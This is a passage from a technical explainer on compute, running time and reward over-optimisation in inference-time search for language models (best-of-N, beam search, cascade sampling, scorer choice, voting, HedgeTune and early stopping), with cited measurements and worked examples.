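With a cache, token guidance needs less than a tenth of the FLOPs of best-of-64, but without one it needs about 39 times as many. A claim that one method needs less compute than another therefore means little unless it specifies what the program reuses.

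Reprocessing the text can also change what the generator writes next. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* that many guided searches append the chosen step to the earlier text and encode everything again. The tokeniser may then split the text differently around a space, and special tokens may end up in different places. This can shift the generator's next-token probabilities, which may make the answer worse. Shen and colleagues avoid this by carrying the generator's cache forward from one step to the next.

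### Memory and waiting time

Two searches with the same FLOP count can take very different amounts of time. In round numbers, a realistic GPU performs 100 trillion FLOPs per second and reads 1,000 gigabytes (GB) per second from its memory. An 8B model stored at two bytes per parameter occupies 16 GB. To write one token, the GPU has to read all 16 GB, which takes 16 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.16 milliseconds. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 16 seconds, and the GPU's arithmetic units are idle for 99% of that time.

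The GPU can use this spare capacity to write other answers. Once it has read a parameter, applying it to the next token of 64 answers takes little more time than applying it to one. Generating 64 answers together may therefore take only slightly longer than 16 seconds. Scoring time grows with the number of answers, because the scorer can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. An 8B scorer needs 0.16 seconds for one answer and about 10 seconds for 64. The whole search takes roughly 26 seconds, compared with 16 for generating a single answer, even though it uses 128 times as many FLOPs.

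Successive steps can't run in parallel, because each continues from the one before. Beam search has to stop and score after every step, and each round lasts as long as its longest continuation. Token guidance runs the scorer before every token. On the same GPU, with an 8B scorer and a cache, this adds another 16 milliseconds per token, so one answer takes 32 seconds. Best-of-64 would finish sooner, despite using about 12 times as many FLOPs.

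GPU memory limits how many answers a model can generate at once. The parameters of two 8B models take up 32 GB. A typical 8B generator also stores about 130 kilobytes of keys and values per token, or 8 GB for 64 answers of 1,000 tokens. If the answers don't all fit, the program generates them in batches, and the waiting time grows with the number of batches. Two 70B models need 280 GB for their parameters alone, so developers usually spread them over several GPUs.

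### Measured running times

ARGS needs a small scorer to keep its slowdown modest. Khanov and colleagues report that, with ten candidates per token, it took 1.9 times as long as decoding that always takes the most likely token. The generator had 2.7 billion parameters, and the scorers they trained for this family of models had 125 million or 350 million. The formula for token guidance with a cache gives 1.5 for the smaller scorer and 2.3 for the larger, so the measurement is in the expected range. But in their main experiments they trained the scorer from the same 7B model as the generator, and for that pair the formula gives a slowdown of 11 times.

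Lin and Zhang timed several searches with an 8B generator and an 8B scorer, on 100 prompts per task. The table lists their times beside FLOP estimates from the formulas above, which assume both models have caches. The beam search in the table keeps six partial answers and extends each in six ways, by up to 30 tokens at a time. ARGS scores 25 candidates per token. GGRO writes eight versions of each segment, scores them and computes gradients; computing the gradients takes about as much work as scoring. Cascade sampling, explained below, has no fixed number of candidates.

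| Search | Estimated FLOPs, as a multiple of one unscored answer | Minutes for 100 short chat replies | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 128 | 201 | 1,293 |
| Beam search | 72 | 327 | 1,860 |
| ARGS | 26 | 212 | 1,455 |
| GGRO | 24 | 252 | 367 |
| Cascade sampling | varies | 92 | 528 |

The FLOP estimates predict these times poorly. On MMLU-Pro, ARGS was estimated to need a fifth of the computation of best-of-64 but took 12% longer, and beam search was estimated to need just over half but took 44% longer. Both methods have to alternate between the generator and the scorer, while best-of-64 can write many answers at once. A lack of caching may also have contributed. If the scorer reread the answer from the beginning after every 30 tokens, it would process about 18,000 tokens to score a 1,000-token answer.

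GGRO took 28% as long as best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro but 26% longer on the short replies. Lin and Zhang set a higher uncertainty threshold for the reasoning tasks, so GGRO intervened less often there. A higher threshold can reduce quality. In a test on 100 harmful requests, raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced inserted tokens from 9.7% to 6.3% of the text but increased the share of successful attacks from 26% to 38%. Lin and Zhang did not time the generator without a search, so their figures don't show how much time a search adds.

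They also measured peak memory on a single A6000, a GPU with 48 GB. On the full set of harmful requests, cascade sampling used 29 GB, roughly the size of the two models' parameters. GGRO used 32 GB, and best-of-64 used 44 GB, partly because the program generated 16 answers at a time to make full use of the GPU. Smaller batches would have needed less memory but more time.

Hardware and software can affect running time more than the choice of search does. Beam search took nearly 19 minutes per MMLU-Pro question in Lin and Zhang's test. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that a run over 500 MATH problems with a 7B generator took one to five hours, depending on the number of candidates (up to 256). That is 7 to 36 seconds per problem. They used A100 and H100 GPUs, possibly several at once, and a software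 library designed to process many texts together.

### Scoring less often

Beam search usually scores after every step, which may be more often than necessary. When Chen and colleagues examined one 8B process reward model, more than half of its score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. They designed a method called VG-Search that scores only once every g steps. With four alternatives per surviving solution, one cycle works as follows:

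1. The scorer rates all the candidates, and the search keeps the best quarter.
2. The generator extends each survivor by g − 1 steps, without alternatives.
3. The generator writes four alternative next steps for each survivor.

The generator writes g + 3 steps per survivor for every g steps of progress, compared with 4g in ordinary beam search, which reduces the number of generated steps by a factor of 4g/(g + 3).

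| Steps between scorings (g) | Text written, compared with beam search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 44% |

Most of the saving comes from generating fewer alternatives. Chen and colleagues count a fixed amount of compute per scorer call, regardless of text length, which makes scoring appear to add almost no compute. If the scorer uses a cache and its compute is counted for each new token, their 1.5B scorer adds about 21% to the compute used by the 7B generator. The percentage saved stays the same because the scorer processes exactly the tokens that the generator produces.

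Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 3.6 percentage points over best-of-N and a saving of over 52% in compute. The largest gain comes from choosing g on the test problems themselves. When they chose g on 250 separate problems, VG-Search used 41% to 54% less compute than beam search and was 0.6 to 3.1 points more accurate. They chose a different g for each difficulty level using the dataset's labels, which ordinary requests don't have. On MATH, a 3B general-purpose generator still did best when the search scored every step, and the hardest problems often needed scoring at every step or every second step.

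The study did not examine over-optimisation. When the number of candidates rose from 128 to 256, beam search's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.8%, a difference of only two or three of the 500 problems. VG-Search's accuracy did not fall. The searches chose the final answer by majority vote, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the scorer's errors.

### Accepting the first good segment

Best-of-N writes all N answers even if the first is excellent. Cascade sampling, one of the methods in Lin and Zhang's comparison, stops trying as soon as it has something good enough. It ends a segment wherever the generator becomes uncertain about the next token, so the length of the blocks adapts to the text. The program then scores the segment and compares the score r with a threshold τ. If r is at least τ, it keeps the segment. Otherwise it keeps it with probability

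e^((r − τ)/0.7)

and writes a new one if it rejects it. A segment that scores 0.7 below the threshold has a 37% chance of surviving, and one that scores 1.4 below has a 14% chance. The threshold starts halfway between the score of the prompt and a target score, then rises steadily towards the target as the answer gets longer.

Rejecting short segments can take much less computation than rejecting whole answers. If each segment has an even chance of passing, the generator writes about twice the length of the answer. Generating whole answers until all ten segments pass would take 1,024 attempts on average, as with the ten-token answer earlier. In practice, rejecting whole answers takes fewer attempts, because a good passage can make up for a weak one in the overall score. In Lin and Zhang's measurements, cascade sampling was only 7% to 16% faster than rejecting whole answers with a fixed threshold.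 On MMLU-Pro, it took 59% less time than best-of-64, but its accuracy was 50.3% against 52.5%.

Lin and Zhang did not test cascade sampling for over-optimisation. Because cascade sampling accepts any answer with a passing score, it should select extreme scores less often than best-of-N does. That protection depends on the threshold, because a very high one would accept only the answers where scoring errors are most common.

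Fadeeva and colleagues' method, verifier-guided self-consistency (VGSC), also stops early, but tries at most five candidates per step. One scorer estimates whether the step is correct, and another estimates whether the solution is likely to end in the right answer. VGSC multiplies the two estimates, raises the product to a power that sets the strength of the guidance, and accepts the step with that probability. If it rejects all five candidates, it picks one at random, favouring higher scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

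With a 1.5B generator and a moderate strength setting, VGSC generated 13,839 tokens per problem, 30% fewer than beam search guided by the step scorer. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that VGSC used 265 trillion FLOPs, compared with 339 trillion for beam search. They assume that the two 7B scorers, which differ only in their last four layers, share the computation for the other 24. In the experiments, the scorers ran separately, which by the same formula takes about 432 trillion FLOPs, 27% more than beam search. The reported saving therefore requires an implementation that the researchers did not run.

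They tested whether larger searches reduce accuracy by increasing the number of solutions and the number of candidates per step together, from one to eight, on subsets of 100 problems. On Olympiad maths problems and science questions, which differed from the scorers' training data, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. With the step scorer, accuracy began to fall at about three solutions on the science questions and five on the Olympiad problems. VGSC's accuracy held up better. The results give accuracy at each level of computation but not the corresponding scores, so they show the harm from a larger search but not whether the proxy reward kept rising.

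### Scorers that read the generator's hidden states

A separate scorer processes every answer from scratch, although the generator has already done similar work while writing it. A hidden-state scorer, or probe, uses the generator's internal numbers as input. Fadeeva and colleagues tested one called ReProbe, which has about 19 million parameters. ReProbe adds about 1% to the computation needed to run a 1.5B generator, while a 7B scorer multiplies that computation by almost six.

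The table compares the two kinds of scorer in a simple search that generates 25 solutions and takes a vote. In the weighted vote, solutions with higher scores count for more. Accuracy is an average over five sets of maths, science, common-sense and logic problems. The plain-vote results differ slightly because they come from separate runs.

| Scorer and vote | Estimated FLOPs per problem (trillions) | Average accuracy |
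|---|---|---|
| No scorer, plain vote | 45 | 56.2% |
| 7B scorer, weighted vote | 253 | 59.4% |
| No scorer, plain vote (run with probes) | 48 | 55.5% |
| Probe, weighted vote | 49 | 55.0% |

The probe added almost no compute, but it didn't improve the vote. The 7B scorer added 3.2 points but took more than five times the compute. A probe also needs access to the generator's internal states, and Fadeeva and colleagues train a new one for each generator.

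Beam search made the probe's weakness more visible. Guided by a probe that predicted the final outcome, it used 28 times as much computation as a single answer but raised average accuracy only from 42.1% to 42.6%. Accuracy fell from 46.2% to 39.8% on science questions and from 29.8% to 25.7% on common-sense questions, which suggests that the search selected for the probe's mistakes. Fadeeva and colleagues ran the probes at only one beam search budget, so we can't tell from their results where the decline began or whether a smaller search would have helped.

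### Keeping the expensive check for the top candidates

A developer can reduce the compute needed for scoring by ranking the answers with a small scorer and running a larger, more accurate one only on those at the top. Suppose an 8B generator writes 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each. If a 70B scorer reads all of them, generation and scoring together take 1.0 × 10^16 FLOPs. If an 8B scorer ranks them and the 70B scorer checks only the top four, the total is 2.6 × 10^15, about a quarter as much.

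An adaptive version checks the answers in order of rank and stops at the first one that passes. If each highly ranked answer has a 60% chance of passing, the program needs fewer than two checks on average. If every answer near the top fails, the program can generate more, so it uses the most computation on requests where the first batch was poor. The check can be a language model or, for a programming task, a slow set of tests, in which case the benefit of ranking depends on how long the tests take.

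These calculated savings don't account for over-optimisation, which affects the initial ranking as much as any other search. In the earlier worked example, where incorrect answers' scores had the wider spread, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was correct only 37% of the time. A perfect check would reject it the other 63% of the time, so the scorer's mistakes would lead to extra checks instead of wrong answers. But if the program checks only the top few answers, it can reject them all and miss a correct one further down the list. A learned check may also overrate the same answers as the initial scorer, particularly if the two learned from similar data.

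## More samples, a better scorer or a larger model

A developer with a fixed amount of compute per request can generate more candidates, use a better scorer on fewer candidates, or switch to a larger generator, which may leave enough compute for only one answer. The developer can roughly compare the first two options using the reward curve and the FLOP formulas, but needs measurements to assess the third.

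### The price of each extra sample

The table uses the illustrative reward curve from earlier, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.16. Gold reward is measured in standard deviations above the average single answer.

| Samples | Gold reward | Change from the row above | Extra samples per 0.01 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | |
| 4 | 0.54 | +0.54 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.79 | +0.25 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.92 | +0.13 | 4 |
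| 256 | 0.98 | +0.06 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | +0.02 | 370 |
| 60,000 | 0.93 | −0.07 | no gain |

Going from 16 samples to 256 takes 16 times as much compute and raises the gold reward from 0.79 to 0.98. Going from 256 to 60,000 takes 234 times as much compute and lowers the gold reward to 0.93, which about 80 samples would have achieved. The compute would probably do more good elsewhere long before the gold reward starts to fall.

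### When a larger scorer pays for itself

In Gao and colleagues' experiments β fell as the scorer grew, which moves the turning point to a larger N. But a larger scorer also makes every candidate more expensive. Suppose an 8B generator writes 1,000-token answers, and the developer replaces an 8B scorer with a 70B one. Each candidate now costs 4.9 times as much. Suppose also that the new scorer lowers β from 0.16 to 0.12 and leaves α alone. (These values are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.)

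| Budget in FLOPs | Samples with the 8B scorer | Gold reward | Samples with the 70B scorer | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 × 10^14 | 16 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 × 10^15 | 64 | 0.92 | 13 | 0.83 |
| 8.2 × 10^15 | 256 | 0.98 | 52 | 1.02 |
| 3.3 × 10^16 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 210 | 1.15 |

With a small compute budget, using the larger scorer gives worse results than drawing more samples, because it leaves too few candidates to choose from. The two options perform equally well when the budget allows about 160 samples with the small scorer. If the generator also has 70B parameters, switching to the larger scorer takes only 1.8 times as much compute per candidate, and the two options perform equally well at about 27 samples.

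### Voting without a scorer

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no scorer. The generator writes N solutions, and a program groups them by final answer and returns the most common answer. This only works when a program can tell that two answers are the same, which is easy for a number and hard for an essay.

Majority voting has no scorer to over-optimise, but its accuracy can still fall with more samples. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, and the generator is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 45% of the time on the other half. One sample is right 67.5% of the time on average, and a majority vote among three is right 69.9% of the time. With 101 votes, accuracy falls to about 58%, because adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the harder problems.

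Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared voting with scored selection on a 32B generator that writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. They trained a 1.5B-parameter scorer on solutions from ten models, using the Bradley–Terry loss to push the score of each correct solution above the scores of incorrect ones. At answer time, the scorer's input was the final write-up without the reasoning before it.

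The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved with 32 solutions. AIME is an American maths competition for strong school students, LiveBench Math is a mixed set of maths problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
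| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic vote | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-32 did worse than the plain vote on all three maths sets, by 2.9 to 5.8 points, even though it used the scorer and the vote didn't. On GPQA it did 0.4 points better. Combining the scorer with voting beat both on all four sets. The weighted vote combines them by adding up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer. The pessimistic vote averages those scores and subtracts a penalty, which is large for answers that few solutions reach.

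On AIME 2024, Montgomery and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-N soon levelled off and even fell as N grew. Adding solutions can't lower the highest score, so the decline is over-optimisation. Both combined methods kept improving.

Fadeeva and colleagues derive a result that helps explain the difference. If each score were the true probability that a solution is correct, an answer's total score in a weighted vote, divided by N, would estimate how often the generator writes a correct solution with that answer. More samples make this estimate more accurate. Best-of-N uses the maximum score, so one badly overrated solution is enough to make it select a wrong answer. A weighted vote can still select a wrong answer if the scorer consistently overrates a common one.

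Adding the scorer to the vote improves results by only 0.5 to 2.5 points. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 2.5 points there is less than one problem. The researchers report narrow confidence intervals, but these come from redrawing solutions to the same problems, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on new ones.

Scoring added little to the search's compute or running time. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10^16 FLOPs on average, and scoring them took 4.1 × 10^14, or 2.0% as much. On one H100 GPU, generation took 1,434 seconds and scoring took 1.7 seconds, or about 0.1% as long.

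That trade-off depends on the two models' sizes and on how much text the scorer processes. With a 7B scorer and a 1.5B generator, a pairing that Fadeeva and colleagues tested, scoring a solution takes almost five times as much compute as generating it. A plain vote using the same compute as a scored vote could therefore include more than five times as many solutions.

### Numeric scores against written critiques

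Montgomery and colleagues also compared their small scorer, which outputs only a number, with Heimdall, a 32B model that writes a critique of each solution before judging it. Writing one critique for each of the 32 solutions took 3.1 × 10^16 FLOPs, about 1.5 times as much compute as generating the solutions and 76 times as much as scoring them with the small scorer.

At a fixed budget, critiques therefore leave compute for fewer candidates. On AIME 2025, Heimdall did best with two critiques per solution, but the numeric scorer combined with voting was more accurate at every budget below 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs. The numeric methods led by 6.1 points at 5 × 10^15 FLOPs and by 2.5 points at 1 × 10^16. By the reported compute figures, 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs is enough for about 34 solutions with numeric scores, or eight or nine with two critiques each. Above that budget, extra solutions add little, and critiques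 start to give higher accuracy.

The paper's headline lead of 15.3 points needs careful reading because it applies to a time limit of 13.8 minutes. According to the paper's timings, generating one solution and critiquing it twice takes 13.8 minutes, while the numeric method can generate and score 16 solutions in about 13 minutes. The comparison therefore appears to be between a search over 16 solutions and a single solution, where even a perfect critique couldn't have changed the result. At 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to critique four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

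Montgomery and colleagues also cite Singhi and colleagues, who found that written critiques needed up to eight times the compute to match a plain majority vote.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, reached a more favourable verdict on written-out scoring. They trained a scorer called ThinkPRM to check each step of a solution in writing, using 1,000 example critiques that contain about 8,000 step labels. Their numeric rival started from the same base model and learned from about 712,000 labels. The results at equal numbers of candidates were:

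- In a beam search on 100 MATH problems, the 1.5B written-out scorer led by about 5 points.
- On 86 physics questions from GPQA, the written-out scorer led by 8 points, or about seven questions. The numeric scorer's accuracy dropped sharply at 32 candidates.
- On 200 programming problems, the lead was 4.5 points.

Both scorers were trained only on maths, so the physics and programming results suggest that written checking generalises better to subjects outside its training. The drop on physics also happened with a weighted vote, so voting doesn't always protect against a poor scorer.

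Two scorers given the same number of candidates can use very different amounts of compute. ThinkPRM's critiques mostly ran to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. If a 32B generator writes 1,000-token solutions and a 14B scorer writes 3,000 tokens about each, every candidate takes 1.9 times as much compute as it would if the scorer only read the solution. The compute for 32 critiqued candidates would therefore cover 61 with numeric scores. But on the physics questions, where accuracy was already dropping at 32, the extra candidates might well have lowered it further. A fair test would compare the scorers within the same compute budget, each at its own best N. Khalifa and colleagues argue that the gains justify the extra compute, but their main comparisons don't give the two kinds of scorer equal compute.

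The two studies also differ in the size of their scorers. Heimdall had 21 times as many parameters as the numeric scorer it was compared with, while ThinkPRM had the same number as its counterpart. Much of the 76-fold difference in compute therefore comes from size, and the rest from the text the scorer writes. If a 1.5B scorer wrote 3,000 tokens about each of Montgomery and colleagues' long solutions, the writing would add only about 1.4% to the compute used to generate them. Neither study tested a small scorer that writes out its evaluation with a generator that reasons at such length.

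### A larger generator for the same total compute

Snell and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a small generator with search could beat a model about 14 times larger that gave one answer, always taking the most likely token. Their comparison includes training compute. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each training token, compared with 2 for each generated token. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data, needs M times as much compute for training and for each token it generates.

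Let R be the number of tokens a model generates over its working life divided by the number it trained on. The smaller model avoids the larger one's extra training, and can spend the saving on search. The total costs match when the smaller model multiplies its inference compute by

M + 3 × (M − 1)/R

With M = 14, this gives the following budgets for the three ratios that Snell and colleagues tested.

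| Tokens generated per training token (R) | Answers the small model can generate per question |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 |
| 0.79 | about 63 |
| 22 | about 16 |

A heavily used model has a high R. Its training cost is spread over so many requests that avoiding that cost saves little per question.

The outcome depended on both R and the difficulty of the question, which the researchers again graded by the small generator's success rate. Search with the small model was generally better on easy and medium questions and when R was low, while the larger model was generally better on hard questions and when R was high. On the hardest questions, search helped the small model very little, even with a large compute budget.

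They found much the same pattern when the small model used its compute for revisions. They trained it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one, so that it learned to improve on its earlier attempts. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so a scorer or a vote still had to choose among the attempts. When they adjusted the mix of revisions and fresh attempts to each difficulty level, the method could beat best-of-256 with 64 samples. Using all the compute for successive revisions worked best on easy questions, while harder ones also needed some fresh attempts.

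Several choices in the comparison favour the small model. It counts only generated tokens when matching compute. If the scorer is as large as the small generator, counting the scorer's compute too would roughly halve the number of answers in the table. The comparison again leaves out the compute for sorting questions by difficulty, and the sorting used the correct answers. The larger model was trained on the same amount of data as the small one, which may not be the best use of its training budget, and it was run without search.

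For someone choosing between two finished models, the training compute has already been used, so the formula reduces to M. That allows 14 unscored answers from the small model, or 7 with a scorer of the same size. This is close to the R = 22 case, the least favourable to search.

In the invented example, one answer from a 70B generator takes 8.75 times as much compute as one from an 8B generator. That is about the same compute as generating four 8B answers and scoring them with an 8B model. On the illustrative curve, best-of-4 gains 0.54 standard deviations, so the larger model is the better choice if its average answer beats the smaller model's by more than that.

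### A ceiling that no budget can raise

Search on a weaker model can stop improving results even with unlimited compute. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a fixed set of human-written tests. No learned scorer is involved, but the tests miss some bugs, and a wrong program that passes is a false positive.

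On a given task, a generator's passing program is equally likely to be correct however many attempts the generator gets. So if a stronger model's first attempt is correct more often than a weaker model's passing programs are, the weaker model can't match it by resampling.

The paper gives figures for the Llama 3.1 8B model on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The researchers class 58% of the tasks as easy, where a single attempt has an 87% chance of being correct, and 42% as hard, where the chance is 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows what these figures imply, assuming that a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and that returning nothing counts as zero.

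| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program that passes | Nothing passes | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.43 |

Accuracy never exceeds 72%, so more attempts can't match a model that gets 75% right on the first attempt. Later attempts also help less, because easy tasks usually get a passing program at once and the tasks left after a few attempts are mostly hard. On these figures, only 37% of the programs that pass on hard tasks are correct.

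A better checker raises the maximum accuracy. If the tests accepted 5% of wrong programs instead of 25%, unlimited attempts would reach 89%. Improving the tests would therefore help this model more than any number of extra samples.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect by sampling at least 200 programs per task from most models, then running those that passed the original tests through a much more thorough set. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. This pattern held across several model families and on a second benchmark. Several models would have scored below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

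They also measured the best number of attempts when wrong programs do harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. If it does more harm than that, it can be best not to try at all. The best number varied a lot when the harm was smaller, and was much higher for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers found no intuitive reason for this.

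Passing a wrong program is a different failure from over-optimisation. A pass-or-fail checker gives every passing program the same score, so the share of correct programs levels off but doesn't fall. More attempts do harm only by replacing a visible failure with a wrong program that passes. Best-of-N search with a learned scorer can have both problems, because its accuracy can level off and then fall.

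The ceiling is consistent with Snell and colleagues' result. Their small model beat the larger one on questions it could often answer on its own, where a selected answer was likely to be right. It did poorly on the hardest questions, where correct candidates were rare and the scorer had many more chances to pick a wrong one.

### Model size in generators that reason at length

Newer generators produce thousands of tokens of reasoning per answer, so a developer can also use more compute by allowing longer reasoning. Montgomery and colleagues cut off their 32B generator's reasoning at lengths from 0 to 16,384 tokens and drew 32 solutions at each length. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose roughly with the logarithm of the length, so each doubling raised it by about the same amount. The two scored votes stayed more accurate than the plain vote at every length, while best-of-32 fell behind.

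They also ran the search with generators of 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters from the same family. Larger generators solved more problems, with diminishing returns. Best-of-N was slightly worse than a plain vote when N was small and much worse when N was large. Both scored votes beat the plain vote at every generator size. With only four solutions, scored voting raised the 32B model from 66.8% to 79.7% on AIME 2024, about the level of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

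In these runs, best-of-N remained weak at large N even with a larger generator. All the runs used the same 1.5B scorer, so they can't show how far a larger scorer would delay the decline, or whether the delay would be worth the extra compute. Khalifa and colleagues trained scorers of several sizes, but didn't vary generator and scorer size together to locate the turning point. The break-even points calculated earlier for a 70B scorer therefore rest on a curve fitted to much smaller models from 2022, and a developer would have to measure both scorers on their own requests before relying on those estimates.

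## Methods that limit over-optimisation

A developer who knows the point at which more search starts to make answers worse can stop before it. But finding that point requires graded answers, and it changes with the reward model, the generator and the task. Some methods therefore estimate the stopping point, while others select answers less greedily, lower the scores of unfamiliar answers or improve the reward model.

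### Choosing N from graded examples

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune, which calculates the best N from a sample of graded answers:

1. Generate answers to typical prompts, and record the proxy reward and true reward of each one.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its rank u, the fraction of answers that score lower.
3. Estimate m(u), the average true reward at each rank.
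4. Find the N at which a slightly larger search would neither raise nor lower the average true reward, and round it to a whole number.

For best-of-N, step 4 means solving

∫ m(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

The left side is the rate at which the average true reward changes with N. Suppose m(u) = u − 0.8u^99, an invented curve that rises until about the 96th percentile and then drops to 0.2 at the top. The equation's solution is then N = 11.4, so HedgeTune would choose 11. The average true reward is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.84 for best-of-11, 0.59 for best-of-100 and 0.27 for best-of-1,000.

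The calibration happens once, and the search afterwards takes no more compute than ordinary best-of-N. Grading takes the most resources, because many random samples must be graded to include enough of the top-scoring answers that determine where the peak lies. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting grades from a language model or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. HedgeTune would then find the best N according to those grades, which may contain some of the same mistakes as the scorer's.

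If the true reward has several peaks, the equation has several solutions, and some of them are local minima. A developer who already has the graded sample can avoid this problem by calculating the average true reward for every N and choosing the N with the highest average.

HedgeTune found the peak in the artificial case described earlier, where the scorer was wrong only about its highest-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues also trained scorers with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. They searched over 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and found good settings by trying a range of values. When a scorer's ratings conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was no search.

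### Stopping without graded examples

Yano and colleagues estimate the stopping point from the scores alone, using their theory of competition between the tails of correct and incorrect answers. Their program works as follows:

1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
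3. If the lower group has the wider spread, use the two means and standard deviations to calculate N*, the point at which the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one.
4. If N* is no larger than the number of answers drawn so far, stop and return the highest-scoring answer. Otherwise, draw more and repeat, up to a fixed limit.

In the earlier worked example, where N* was 23, a perfect fit would stop the search at 32 samples. That is past the peak at seven samples but well before 235, where the entire gain had been lost.

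The table gives accuracy on the collection of maths and programming problems from the earlier study, with a limit of 8,192 samples. The middle columns cover only the problems where over-optimisation occurred.

| Scorer | All problems, full search | All problems, early stopping | Over-optimised problems, 32 samples | Over-optimised problems, full search | Over-optimised problems, early stopping | Compute saved |
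|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

In these searches, early stopping prevented only 29% to 44% of the drop in accuracy on over-optimised problems between 32 and 8,192 samples. Always stopping at 32 samples would have protected those problems better, but it would have lowered accuracy on the whole collection to between 31% and 34%.

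At smaller limits, early stopping shortened the search but had little other benefit. With the 1.7B scorer and a limit of 256 samples, it saved 17% of the compute and reached 34.8% accuracy. Judging by the results for 128 and 256 samples, a fixed search of the same average size, about 211 samples, would have been about as accurate. The advantage is clearer for the Allen Institute scorer at a limit of 8,192, where early stopping reached 35.0% and a fixed search of the same average size would have reached about 34.2%.

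The method needs no labels, and fitting two curves to a list of scores takes almost no compute. Its main assumption is that the group with the higher mean is the correct one. Yano and colleagues found that the incorrect group had the higher mean in 11% of cases. Stopping early could do harm only when the correct answers also had the wider spread, which happened in 1.4% of all cases. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the means would cut this to 0.4%, but would also reduce the share of cases where the rule can help from 71% to 57%.

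These percentages come from the labelled scores of correct and incorrect answers. A curve fitted without labels might separate long answers from short ones rather than correct answers from incorrect ones. If the generator is right only 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that the first 32 answers are all wrong, and both fitted groups would then consist of wrong answers.

### Choosing high scores most of the time

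Soft best-of-N scores the same N answers as best-of-N but picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to win. The chance of picking answer i is

P(i) = e^(λ × rᵢ) / (e^(λ × r₁) + … + e^(λ × r_N))

where r₁ to r_N are the scores and λ controls how strongly the choice favours high ones. At λ = 0 every answer has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

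The table applies the formula to the four invented answers about the wine stain.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Chance at λ = 0 | Chance at λ = 2 | Chance under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with a useless step | 2.1 | 7 | 25% | 78% | 100% |
| Short and correct | 1.4 | 9 | 25% | 19% | 0% |
| Dry cleaner | 0.3 | 4 | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Bleach | −0.8 | 0 | 25% | 0.2% | 0% |

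Soft best-of-N still usually returns the long answer. At λ = 2 its average true reward is 7.3, compared with 7.0 for best-of-4, because it sometimes picks the short answer. It also has a small chance of returning the bleach answer. If the scorer had ranked the answers correctly, this randomness would only have lowered the average.

The best λ also depends on true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues show that if the true reward peaks at some λ, the returned answers' scores are uncorrelated with their true rewards there. If higher-scoring returned answers are still better on average, the developer should raise λ, and if they are worse, lower it. In their artificial case, where the scorer was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N once N reached about 50. Soft selection also gave modest gains in some of the robot experiments. It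 requires no extra generation or scoring, but the developer has to choose both N and λ.

### Drawing a random number of samples

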